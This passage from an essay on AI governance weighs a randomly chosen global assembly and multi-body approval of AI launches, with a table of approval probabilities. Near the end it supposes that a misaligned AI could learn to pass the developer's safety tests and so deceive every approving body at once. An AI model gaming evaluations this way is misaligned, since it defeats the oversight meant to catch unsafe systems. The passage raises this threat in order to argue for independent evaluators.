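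A worldwide assembly of 100 randomly chosen people would have about 18 members from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. Its votes could easily differ from the world's opinion by ten percentage points by chance, so a narrow majority would be weak evidence of what most people want. Governments would also have to agree to follow its advice, even though the most powerful ones would have only a few citizens among its members.

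These bodies could also share the decision, for example if a launch needed approval from several of them. Suppose each of the four has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe system and an 80% chance of approving a safe one, and their errors are independent.

| Approvals needed out of four | Chance of approving an unsafe launch | Chance of approving a safe launch |
|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 99.8% |
| Two | 1.4% | 97% |
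| Three | 0.05% | 82% |
| Four | 0.0006% | 41% |

Requiring approval from two or three of the four bodies removes most of the danger from a single optimist without giving each body a veto. But their errors would be correlated if they all relied on the developer's own safety tests. A misaligned AI that learned to pass those tests could deceive all four bodies at once, and requiring more approvals would achieve little. Each body would need its own evaluators, with access to the model and the freedom to publish their findings.
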